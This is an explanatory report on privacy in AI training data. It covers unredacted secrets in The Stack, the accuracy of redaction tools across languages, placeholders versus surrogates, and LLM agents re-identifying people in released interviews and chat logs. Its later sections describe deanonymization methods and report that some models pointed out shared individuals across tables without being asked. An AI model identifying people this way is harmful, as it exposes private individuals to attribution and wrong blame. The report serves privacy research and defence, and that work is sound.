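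Better detectors may already exist. Tyagi and colleagues compared several on CredData, a benchmark of real code in which synthetic credentials replace the originals. Samsung's CredSweeper and OpenAI's Privacy Filter beat two widely used rule-based scanners, including detect-secrets. Running StarPII on the same benchmark would be an easy first check, but it would not settle the question of new formats. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes CredData as the only public benchmark of its kind and counts only 67 authentication keys and tokens in it, 1.5% of the credentials.

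### What each version of The Stack contains

BigCode redacted the code that it trained its models on. The datasets it published under the name The Stack were a different matter.

| Version | Full size | What users can obtain | Redacted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | 6.4 TB | The files | No, but BigCode also released a redacted training set |
| 2 (2024) | 67.5 TB | Identifiers for files in an outside archive | No |
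| 3 (2026) | 113.7 TB | The files, as a raw corpus and a 15.9 TB training set | Training set only |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* warns that files in version 1 of the dataset may contain email addresses, IP addresses and keys, and describes the redaction method as "still a work in progress". BigCode released the redacted code separately as the 783-gigabyte *StarCoder Training Dataset*. It had selected version 1 from a 102-terabyte collection that only the project's own stewards were allowed to use.

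Version 2 listed identifiers that users could look up in Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, but didn't include the code itself. A maintainer confirmed in a discussion on Hugging Face that BigCode had removed names, email addresses and keys before training StarCoder 2, and that the archived originals still contained them. The maintainer added that a redacted version "will be available soon as a separate dataset", but the version 3 documentation still describes version 2 as providing only file identifiers. Anyone who wanted to repeat the StarCoder 2 training from these identifiers had to redact the files first to avoid training on the secrets.

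Hugging Face's own code research team released version 3 in July 2026. The training set holds about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, the project folders in which GitHub stores code. The team removed near-duplicates and low-quality files from it and ran StarPII on the rest, but warns that some email addresses, IP addresses and keys may remain. The raw corpus covers 224 million repositories. Its card, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, tells users that the contents are unredacted and that "You are responsible for performing PII redaction on any data you derive" from them. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

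### Whether to publish the raw corpus

The main argument for publishing the raw files is that redaction cannot be undone. Three of every eight strings that StarPII marks as keys are something else, and a user of the training set cannot restore them. A team with a better detector can redo the redaction if it has the raw files, but if it has only the training set, it can only search for what StarPII missed. *StarCoder* shows how quickly a method can improve, since BigCode replaced its first detector within months.

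Processing mistakes can also stay hidden for years. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report on the release, says that the version 3 team found a bug that had made BigCode discard more files from version 2 than it intended. Keeping a raw copy makes it possible to repair such errors and lets outsiders study the filtering. For example, researchers can measure a detector's recall only if they know what the files contained before redaction.

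The raw corpus still holds files that developers have deleted since August 2025, though supporters can point out that all of this code was public on GitHub at that time. The raw files also include the saved output of notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. This output, which Hugging Face strips from the training set, can include rows of data about people from a table the programmer was working on.

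Leaving redaction to users is a weak safeguard because somebody looking for passwords has no reason to redact them. Scanning the data also takes a lot of computing. BigCode needed 800 hours on a high-end graphics chip to scan 815 gigabytes. At that rate the raw corpus would take about 112,000 hours, or more than ten weeks on 64 chips. A careful laboratory might pay for that, at least for the part it uses.

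Publishing both the raw corpus and the redacted training set also exposes the secrets that StarPII found. Each file keeps its repository and path in both versions, so an attacker can match the two copies and read the original password wherever the training set has `<PASSWORD>`, without running a detector. Hugging Face's redaction still makes a model trained on the cleaned files less likely to repeat somebody's password, but it no longer protects anyone from a person who reads the files.

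BigCode releases the 12,000 labeled snippets only to people who apply and agree to use them for removing personal information. Hugging Face lists similar terms for StarPII. The raw corpus contains far more of the same material but is free to download.

The case for raw files is much stronger for names and email addresses than for working secrets. Researchers who study duplicates, licences or code quality do not need real passwords, and CredData shows that even research on finding keys can use synthetic ones. Hugging Face could replace every key it can recognize with an invented key of the same format and leave the rest of the raw corpus as it is. This would miss some secrets and change a few harmless strings, but the corpus would remain almost as useful and would no longer contain the keys that are easiest to find.

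## Removing identifiers from web text and conversations

Most names in source code belong to programmers. A name on a web page may belong to a private person, a president or a character in a novel, and a redactor has to work out which. If it deletes every name, a history article no longer identifies the people it describes. Some names do not refer to a person. Doctors grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, for example, and a medical note makes less sense without the word "Gleason".

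Whether an identifier is sensitive depends partly on where the text comes from. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone number, which may be harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a patient's file. Conversations add another difficulty because people mention relatives, colleagues and doctors who took no part in them. A chat service that releases its logs can search them for the account holder's name, but it has no list of the other people mentioned.

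### Four methods on one paragraph

Here is an invented forum post.

```text
I'm Dana Whitlock and I run the booking system at the Alderbrook clinic.
My brother Jordan, who has epilepsy, just flew home from Jordan with a life
of Abraham Lincoln and a Sherlock Holmes novel. The shop charged my card,
4111 1111 1111 1111, twice for order 8302 5517 4406 2931. Has this happened
to anyone else? Write to dana.whitlock@alderbrook.example.
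```

The method that needs the least computation is a set of search patterns, like those BigCode first used on code. A pattern for card numbers matches any 16 digits, so it would also match the order number. A checksum distinguishes the two. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of ten. The card number here gives 30 and the order number gives 65, so the program redacts only the card number. One random number in ten still passes, so the program could wrongly redact many numbers in a dataset with millions of long ones.

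```text
The shop charged my card, <CARD>, twice for order 8302 5517 4406 2931.
Has this happened to anyone else? Write to <EMAIL>.
```

Pattern matching leaves the first two sentences unchanged because no pattern describes a name. A named-entity recogniser, a model trained on labeled text to mark people, places and organisations, can find names. It uses the surrounding words to tell Jordan the brother from Jordan the country. If the publisher removes everything the model marks as a person, the names Lincoln and Holmes will also be removed.

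```text
I'm <NAME> and I run the booking system at the Alderbrook clinic.
My brother <NAME>, who has epilepsy, just flew home from Jordan with a life
of <NAME> and a <NAME> novel.
```

Tools such as Presidio combine the two methods, so they would make both sets of changes. The most expensive option is to give a large language model written instructions, such as "remove private people's names, contact details and health information, but keep public figures and fictional characters".

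```text
I'm <NAME> and I run the booking system at the Alderbrook clinic.
My brother <NAME>, who has <HEALTH>, just flew home from Jordan with a life
of Abraham Lincoln and a Sherlock Holmes novel. The shop charged my card,
<CARD>, twice for order 8302 5517 4406 2931. Has this happened to anyone
else? Write to <EMAIL>.
```

All of these results assume that the method makes no mistakes. Even then, anyone who knows who runs the clinic's booking system can identify Dana.

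The methods differ greatly in how much computing time they need. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, timed the faster ones on résumés of about 520 characters. At those speeds, one computer would need about two days to check a billion such texts using patterns alone, five months using patterns plus a stripped-down name recogniser, and fourteen months using Presidio. They put a typical language model call at about nine seconds, though for a bigger job than redaction, and a billion of those in a row would take 289 years. Publishers can finish sooner by running many machines at once, but they still pay for all the computing.

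### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Small models that specialize in redaction fall between these extremes. The most prominent is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in 2026 for anyone to download, use and modify. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for each token, so it runs on a laptop. It labels every token in a single pass instead of writing out a new version of the text. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also cite gliner-PII, an open redaction model that Nvidia released in 2025.

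Privacy Filter is meant to solve the Lincoln problem by marking private people but not public figures. It has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. It has none for health or religion, so Jordan's epilepsy would stay in the post. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) list preparing text for model training among the filter's intended uses. They also warn that it may miss uncommon names and initials, remove public figures by mistake, and perform worse outside English.

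The line between private and public information is hard to draw, even in OpenAI's own demonstration. The model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, such as a date of birth, but in the sample email OpenAI used to introduce the model, the filter removes a product's launch date.

### What open text datasets remove

The publishers of large text datasets mostly use patterns, and they look for a short list of identifiers.

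| Dataset | Identifiers sought | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (web-crawl part) | Email and IP addresses, social media handles, phone and card numbers, other long codes | Redacted |
| Dolma (web text) | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Masked if a page has five or fewer; page dropped if it has more |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | Email addresses, public IP addresses | Replaced with dummy addresses |
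| German Commons | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card and bank account numbers, web addresses | Replaced with generic values |
| SomaliWeb v1 | None | Email addresses left in |

None of these datasets removes people's names. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed text, used Presidio, a tool that can detect names, but does not list names among the items removed. The cost of running such a tool therefore cannot be the whole explanation in that case. Removing every name would damage biographies, news and fiction throughout a dataset, and these publishers seem to have judged that damage too great.

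Dolma drops pages with more identifiers than a set threshold, treating them as directories or data dumps with little prose worth saving. Such pages are rare, as the counts for C4 showed, so a rule like Dolma's masks identifiers on far more pages than it drops. ROOTS dropped whole documents for poor quality or pornographic spam rather than for personal information. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that their redaction of personal information is "still far from exhaustive".

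Pattern matching can work very well for the identifiers it targets. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web dataset. It found the publisher's placeholders in 3.74% of the sampled documents and a surviving email address in only 0.009%. By that count, the publisher missed an address in roughly one of every 400 documents that had contained one. The true rate may be higher if the auditors also searched by pattern, since patterns miss disguised addresses such as "dana at alderbrook dot example".

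Smaller projects may not redact at all. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that about 7.9% of its 819,322 Somali documents, or about 65,000, contain what looks like an email address, and it leaves any filtering to users. Finding email addresses doesn't require knowing Somali, so pattern matching could have removed most of them with little effort.

### What the tools miss and what they wrongly remove

Published test results range from perfect to very poor, largely because the test texts differ. Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 résumés containing 900 identifiers to remove and 600 work-related terms to keep. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the identifiers, including the applicants' names, which the program had been given, but missed all 100 referees' names. Presidio and two combinations of pattern matching with a name recogniser removed all 900 identifiers and kept all 600 terms.

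Those perfect scores come from an easy test. The generator drew on only ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. The name recogniser had also labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so before the test the researchers gave it a list of words to ignore. They expect every method to miss some identifiers in real text.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much harder test, with 13,427 artificial records covering 25 languages and 51 types of personal information. It reports results for five detectors on 1,000 of the records. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. It also gives recall on the most sensitive items, such as religion, health, criminal offences and dates of birth.

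| Detector | F1, all items | Recall, most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER, a small model that looks for any type the user names | 0.320 | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

Presidio did worst on the information that could hurt people most. It also found only 2% of partial identifiers, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84%. The language models' advantage may be smaller on real text. Vats and colleagues caution that their artificial records may state details such as religion unusually plainly, which would make those details easier to find.

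Privacy Filter's accuracy varies widely between tests. OpenAI reports 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a set of artificial texts. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran it on 32 test sets. On artificial medical questions, its recall was 82% but its precision was only 32%, so about two of every three redactions counted as wrong. Across the test sets, it did best on email addresses and phone numbers, with F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76, and worst on people's names, at 0.40.

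Scores depend partly on how a test counts matches. Uppala required Privacy Filter to mark exactly the right characters, so if it marked "Dr. Whitlock" where the label covered only "Whitlock", that counted as one false detection and one miss. When Vats and colleagues tested the same filter, its F1 score was 0.512 if any overlap counted and 0.171 if the boundaries had to match exactly. For privacy, the looser count is usually more relevant, as long as the overlap covers most of the identifier.

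The labels in the tests also contain mistakes. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) examined an earlier collection from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k and found 1,150 labeling failures, more in email addresses than in any other category. It also found meaningless labels such as "XXXX". When OpenAI corrected the labels in its own test, Privacy Filter's precision rose to almost 97%.

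Training a model to remove identifiers helps, but mainly on text like the training examples. In *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025), a model called DeepSeek-Q1 found 98% of identifiers after training on artificial English texts, but only 69% in a second English collection that included legal, medical and social media text. *PRvL* also describes a kind of error that only rewriting can produce. Given the sentence "Thank you for your interest", one model added a placeholder for a name that wasn't there.

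### Languages other than English

Most redaction tools are designed for English, and publishers of multilingual datasets can't assume they will work as well in other languages. Garza and colleagues tested a conventional name recogniser on English, Spanish and Italian. Its recall fell from 98% in English to 89% in Spanish and 92% in Italian, but its precision fell much further, from 91% to 41% and 30%. In Italian, seven of every ten redactions removed something harmless. DeepSeek-Q1, trained only on English examples, kept both measures above 92% in Spanish and Italian, so a change of language hurt its performance less than a new kind of text did.

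Uppala's results for Privacy Filter cover more languages.

| Language | F1, people's names in news-style text | F1, all identifiers in customer-support messages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| German | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | – |
| French | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Spanish | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Bengali | 0.20 | – |
| Chinese | 0.14 | – |
| Portuguese | 0.07 | – |
| Italian | 0.05 | – |
| Persian | 0.04 | – |
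| Ukrainian | 0.03 | – |

The first column probably understates the filter's performance. Many people in news-style text are public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone, but the test counts each of them as a miss. That can explain low scores in every language, but it does not easily explain why Ukrainian scores so far below English. Bengali scores much higher than Ukrainian even though its words break into more tokens, which counts against an explanation Uppala considered, that the filter splits some languages into too many tokens. The most likely cause is a shortage of training text in the weaker languages, though OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm it.

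A publisher can fix some of this by labeling a small number of examples, which takes very little work compared with building a dataset. Uppala trained an older multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 100 labeled customer-support messages in each of French, German and Spanish, and it beat Privacy Filter in all three. In German, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.83. Uppala appears to have scored XLM-RoBERTa more leniently, by accepting any overlap, so some of the gain may come from the scoring.

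### When people disagree about what is private

Better detectors will not settle every case, because people do not agree on what to remove. Brynjólfsson and colleagues labeled 200 documents by hand, about half of them real. They marked some items as mandatory to remove, such as access keys, and others as dependent on context. They asked 85 people to redact excerpts, who removed 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. The participants removed only 47.7% of the items that depended on context, with some people removing nearly all of them and others hardly any.

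The researchers designed their score around this disagreement. Removing or leaving an item that depends on context doesn't affect a tool's score, but removing only part of one lowers it. Apart from this penalty, the score is the number of mandatory items removed, divided by the total number of mandatory items plus wrongful removals. If a document has ten mandatory items and a tool removes nine of them along with three harmless words, it scores 9/13, or 0.69.

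The best large language models averaged 0.71 over all 200 documents, and Privacy Filter scored 0.58. On the 48 documents that the participants also worked on, the best models scored 0.81, while the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77. A publisher that hired people without special training to check the models' work might therefore not get better redaction.

Removing a sensitive fact is harder than removing an identifier, because a reader can often infer the fact from what remains. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested redaction on 514 texts, mostly Enron emails. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn from the texts and wrote 187 policies stating what to keep secret. A language model then judged which facts a reader could still learn after redaction.

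In Jeon and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini removed 42% of the sensitive facts and kept 76% of the harmless ones when it masked words. When it rewrote the text instead, it removed 63% and kept 57%. A second rewrite removed 81%, the highest share in the study, but kept only 38%. Many of the policies in the test concern business plans and government secrets, so these percentages do not transfer directly to personal information. But a dataset publisher that rewrites posts until nobody can infer anything about the people who wrote them will probably also lose much of the posts' content.

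### Placeholders or invented names

Once a tool has found an identifier, the publisher has to decide what to put in its place. Deleting it can break the sentence. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for using placeholders in the Korean language model's training text. Numbered placeholders preserve more information because they show which mentions refer to the same person, but they can also mislead. Yashwant and colleagues' program gave "Andre Kowalczyk" one number and "Andre" another, so one man appears to be two people.

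Surrogates keep the text looking natural. For example, Dana Whitlock might become Ruth Calder, with a new email address to match. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, tested whether surrogates make better training data than placeholders. They used MIMIC-III, a collection of notes from intensive care patients in which placeholders make up about 6% of the text. They made a second copy that replaced the placeholders with invented names, dates and hospitals, and trained four models on each copy. They then trained all eight to detect identifiers in other medical records.

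Surrogates worked better than placeholders for both sizes of the multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa. For its mainly English relative, RoBERTa, placeholders worked slightly better in the large version, and the small version showed no significant difference. The F1 score, averaged over the types of identifier, never differed by more than 0.4 points out of 100. But the choice of method did affect the text the models produced. When the researchers asked for the missing word after "Dr." in a birth record, the large RoBERTa model trained on placeholders produced an asterisk, and the one trained on surrogates produced "Jones".

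Carelessly chosen surrogates also introduce false information. Landes and colleagues replaced each hidden age with a random number from 1 to 110, so the notes on a premature baby could give an elderly person's age. Such errors hardly matter for training a model to detect ages, but they would ruin a study of patient survival.

The best privacy argument for surrogates is that they hide the identifiers the detector misses. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 names and the detector finds 950. If the publisher replaces those 950 with placeholders, the 50 names still visible are all real, and a stranger can collect them. If the publisher replaces them with surrogates, only one visible name in 20 is real, and the stranger cannot tell which.

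This protection depends on the real names blending in. If a forum thread mentions Dana ten times and the detector misses one mention, the name that differs from the rest is probably the real one. A stranger can also check a suspected name or email address against other websites. A more skilled attacker could train a copy of the publisher's detector on the released text. The copy would tend to find the surrogates, because they replaced the names the original detector caught, and any names it missed would be more likely to be real.

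Hiding the mistakes also makes audits harder, because outside researchers can no longer count the identifiers that a publisher missed. Some publishers keep their replacements recognizable. FineWeb's dummy addresses are easy to spot, and *The German Commons* lists the values it inserted so that users can find and replace them. Anyone can then see what the publisher changed and pick out the real addresses it missed.

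## Re-identifying people after their names are removed

Redaction tools mostly leave indirect identifiers in a transcript, such as a person's job, where they trained and what they are working on. Identifying someone from these details used to take a patient investigator or a purpose-built program, as in the AOL and Netflix cases. AI agents, meaning language models that search the web, read the results and choose their next search, can now do it in minutes.

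### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose Dana Whitlock, the clinic's programmer, posts on a regional forum for several years, and the forum's owner releases the posts after removing every name and address. The region has two million adults. Dana has mentioned four ordinary facts about herself. The shares in this table are invented.

| What Dana has mentioned | Share of adults | Adults who still fit |
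|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 2,000,000 |
| She works at a clinic | 1 in 40 | 50,000 |
| She writes software | 1 in 50 | 1,000 |
| Her brother has epilepsy | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| She cycles to work | 1 in 10 | 1 |

Multiplying the shares like this is correct only if the details are independent, meaning that each is as common among the people still on the list as in the whole region. Real details often go together. If Dana adds that she handles patient records, she rules out hardly anyone, because most clinic staff do too. Other combinations are rarer than the product of their shares. If only one clinic worker in 200 writes software, 250 people remain after the second detail instead of 1,000, and Dana is easier to find.

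Even if the details are independent, a final figure of one does not prove that Dana is the only match. She fits because she wrote the posts, but on average one of the other 1,999,999 adults would fit too, and the chance that none of them does is about 37%. Adding one more detail that applies to a tenth of adults would raise that chance to about 90%.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites a well-known estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population. The same reasoning helps explain this figure. Two genders and 80 years of birth dates give 58,400 combinations. If 8,000 residents of a ZIP code were spread evenly over them, each would share a combination with 0.14 other people on average, so about 87% would share it with nobody. The close match to Sweeney's figure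 is partly luck, because real ZIP codes vary widely in size.

Even when Dana is the only match, a stranger can learn Dana's name only from a source that lists the same details with a name, such as a clinic's staff page. Scientists are unusually easy to identify this way because they publish detailed descriptions of their work under their own names.

### The Anthropic Interviewer release

On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Its model Claude conducted the interviews in text chats of 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 people from a range of jobs, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists (Anthropic, 2025). It redacted some details from the transcripts and reports that all participants consented to their public release.

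The next day Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Anthropic that strangers could identify some of the scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) gives the results. A language model marked 24 of the 125 scientist interviews as mentioning at least one publication. An agent then searched for the work described in each of the 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. For seven interviews, the agent found a match that it gave its highest confidence rating. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the matches. The project in the seventh interview was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by what appeared to be mostly the same team.

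The success rate was 25% (six of 24) among scientists who discussed published work and 4.8% (six of 125) among all the scientists, most of whom had given the agent no publication to look for. Li did not test the 1,125 interviews with other workers, so neither rate applies to the whole release.

Matching an interview to a paper also does not always identify the interviewee. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, though the interviewee's account of their own role may narrow them down. A thesis has one author, so it identifies the interviewee. Li says that some of the six interviews matched to specific works involved a thesis or dissertation but does not say how many, so fewer than six scientists may have been identified individually.

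The interviews contain things that participants might not want their colleagues to read. Some admitted a lack of confidence in their technical skills, some criticized collaborators, and others described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. More participants may become identifiable as the papers they were working on are published.

### What the participants agreed to

Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson made a similar argument in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), and added that the company follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research "where anonymization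 is expected".

Li answers that participants could reasonably have expected anonymity. Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process, but the transcripts show part of what people read. In the general workforce interviews, Claude told participants to "rest assured that anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Li studied a different group, the scientists, so this script is only indirect evidence of what they expected.

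Both accounts can be true. Anthropic's reply addresses the charge that it published the interviews without permission, and it kept its promise in the narrow sense that it attributed nothing to anyone. But a person who agrees to publication after reading such a promise has not clearly agreed to be identifiable. The advice to leave out identifying information was also hard to follow, because Claude asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output, and then asked follow-up questions. A good answer would contain many indirect identifiers. Li told Northeastern University that people reveal themselves "gradually, not in one shot" in such interviews and may not notice how much they have shared.

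Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. By January 8, 2026, Anthropic had edited the dataset's description to make clear that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts, and had done nothing else. It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed or withdrawn the files since then. Researchers were still publishing work on the interviews in October 2026, though they may have used copies they had downloaded earlier.

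Anthropic has since changed the terms for new interviews. For sessions from March 23, 2026, it says it may publish "de-identified responses", in line with choices participants make during the session. This gives participants more say, but it also commits Anthropic to de-identifying the responses it publishes, so it could no longer describe redaction as voluntary.

### Later attempts on the same interviews

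Other researchers soon tried to re-identify people in the same dataset. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attempt on the scientists. Two further studies from Li's group, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), extended it to all 1,250 interviews.

| Study | Interviews covered | Matches accepted |
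|---|---|---|
| Li, January 2026 | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues, February 2026 | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues, March 2026 | The scientist interviews | 6 |
| Li and colleagues, May 2026 | All 1,250 | 53 |
| Wen and Li, October 2026 | All 1,250 | 43 |

The agent that Lermen and colleagues used named 11 scientists and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers rejected two of the 11 matches because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Li reported identifying six scientists, and so did Ko and colleagues. Neither study discloses names, so the two groups of six may overlap, and the combined total could be anywhere between six and 12.

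The two studies of the full dataset put the share of identifiable interviews at 4.2% and 3.4%. In some of the May study's 53 cases, the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors. All five counts rest on the researchers' judgment that a match was right, because the dataset has no list of names to check against. Some accepted matches may be wrong, and the agents have probably missed other people.

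To measure how accurately an agent can re-identify people, Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and asked the agent who each person was. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had never hidden their identities, so people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to identify.

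### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li built a larger test of the same kind. They collected facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work, using web pages those people had linked to. A language model then used some of the facts to write an invented interview for each person in the style of Anthropic's interviews. The researchers removed the remaining names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

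Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of AI models, some with web search and some without. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of these five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a company's safety rules would not necessarily stop someone from using them to re-identify people.

Without web search, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. With search, the main obstacle was finding a page about the right person. When such a page appeared in the results, the models got the name right 91.2% of the time.

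The models also rated their own confidence, and for the six strongest configurations with search, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers were correct. Wrong answers can also do harm. When a model's search results included the right person but it settled on somebody else, it named a specific individual 81.6% of the time, and that individual would then get the blame for another person's remarks.

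These rates do not apply to the general public, because everyone in the test had chosen to be visible online and the researchers took the facts in each interview from public web pages. The 3% to 4% rate found among Anthropic's real interviews is a better guide to the risk of releasing such interviews, although that rate depends on how many participants have a public record of their work.

An agent can also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small invented tables, one with identities and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in up to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero, but made the models slightly worse at the task.

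Such instructions are useful to a company that runs agents for its own staff, but they do not protect a published dataset, because whoever downloads the files also chooses the agent's instructions.

### Chatbot conversations

Unlike interviewees, who are all asked similar questions, chatbot users write about whatever they need help with. *WildChat* (2024) describes the best-known public collection of chatbot conversations, which contains more than a million chats from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish them. Its creators removed the personal information that their software detected, gave no location more specific than a state, and replaced each IP address with a hash. They concluded that it was "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user".

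The hash weakens that claim, because the same IP address always produces the same code. A reader can therefore gather all the conversations from one address and combine the details, as in Dana's case. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a search tool for WildChat that gathers these conversations when a user clicks on the code. In one of the paper's examples, the collected conversations suggested that the person worked for an immigration firm and had pasted in sensitive information about its clients.

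Conversations can also be matched to something the user later published. *Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found 78 WildChat conversations in which staff at two news agencies had asked for help with articles, and matched them to 111 articles on the agencies' websites. One conversation included a complete WhatsApp exchange with a source, including the source's phone number and details of their children's health. After the researchers reported these conversations, WildChat's creators removed them from the public version.

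Researchers sometimes link conversations for harmless reasons. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, linked chats from different IP addresses when the same person seemed to have written them. This let the researchers learn more about each writer, and a stranger could do the same.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, measured how often software can make such links from the text alone. They used 172,509 conversations from WildChat and 3,989 from SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents. Their software treated the older conversations as belonging to known accounts and tried to match the newest quarter to those accounts by similarity of content. It linked at least one conversation to the right account for about 10% of WildChat users and 50% to 75%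 of SWE-Chat users, compared with at most 1% and 5% for random guessing. At the same setting, it wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who had no older conversations.

The WildChat figure is notable because half of the conversations contain 45 words or fewer from the user. The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people, who tend to return to the same projects. In both cases the software matched a conversation to an account, not to a name. The study concerned chat companies, which already know who holds many of their accounts. A stranger with only the public dataset would still need something the person had written under their own name to identify them.

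Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify people from their conversations, using ChatGPT logs from their own research group. From 1,916 sessions they picked 30 conversations that touched on private matters, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them to the agent together. It identified one person correctly, which the researchers could confirm because at most 12 people had contributed to the logs. The agent had narrowed its list of candidates much as in Dana's example. Rough location and employer left a broad group, role and research topic left a smaller one, publications left a few people, and the dates of events in the chats left one. Most of the other conversations only allowed the agent to narrow the list partway.

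Wrong guesses about a person's background can also mislead an attacker trying to identify them. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed the messages in which users stated their own demographics, then had a language model infer each user's age group, gender and country from the rest. The model misclassified half of the women as men, assigned half of the Pakistani users to other countries, and placed no one aged 45 or over in the correct age group. An attacker who relied on such wrong guesses would rule out the right person and might identify someone else instead.

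### What rewriting protects and what it costs

A publisher can respond by rewriting identifying details, for example by changing "a soil chemist at a Scottish university" to "a scientist". Li and colleagues measured how well this protects people and how much research value it removes, using the 53 Anthropic interviews whose speakers they had identified. They applied each method to the transcripts, then had three AI models with web search try to identify the speakers again.

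To measure research value, the researchers listed 340 facts about the speakers' backgrounds and 732 facts about what they said. Pairing background facts with statements from the same interview gave 4,758 combinations, such as a nurse who worries about losing skills. A language model then judged how many of these combinations a reader could still recover from the rewritten text.

| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Combinations kept |
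|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier tool that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed types of detail | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, types chosen for each transcript | 2–7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
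| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

In the researchers' own method, AURA, an agent first searches the web to find out which details in a transcript could identify the speaker, and adds them to a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation. A language model then rewrites the text until it can no longer infer the listed details. AURA marks every passage that changed, drafts several replacements for only those passages, and picks the version that reveals the least. If two versions are equally safe, it keeps the one that preserves more of the content.

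Most of the privacy gain came from choosing the details separately for each transcript. With the fixed list alone, AURA protected people about as well as the earlier tool and kept a little more of the content. The list's eight types of detail do not cover, for example, an unusual laboratory method, which may identify a scientist. For a single rewrite, detailed instructions protected privacy less well than brief ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve.

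The version of AURA in the table that chose the details for each transcript lost about a quarter of the combinations but kept 97.5% of the facts about what people said. Most of the lost information was about the speakers. Researchers could still use the rewritten interviews to study how scientists feel about AI, but they would have more trouble comparing chemists with physicists.

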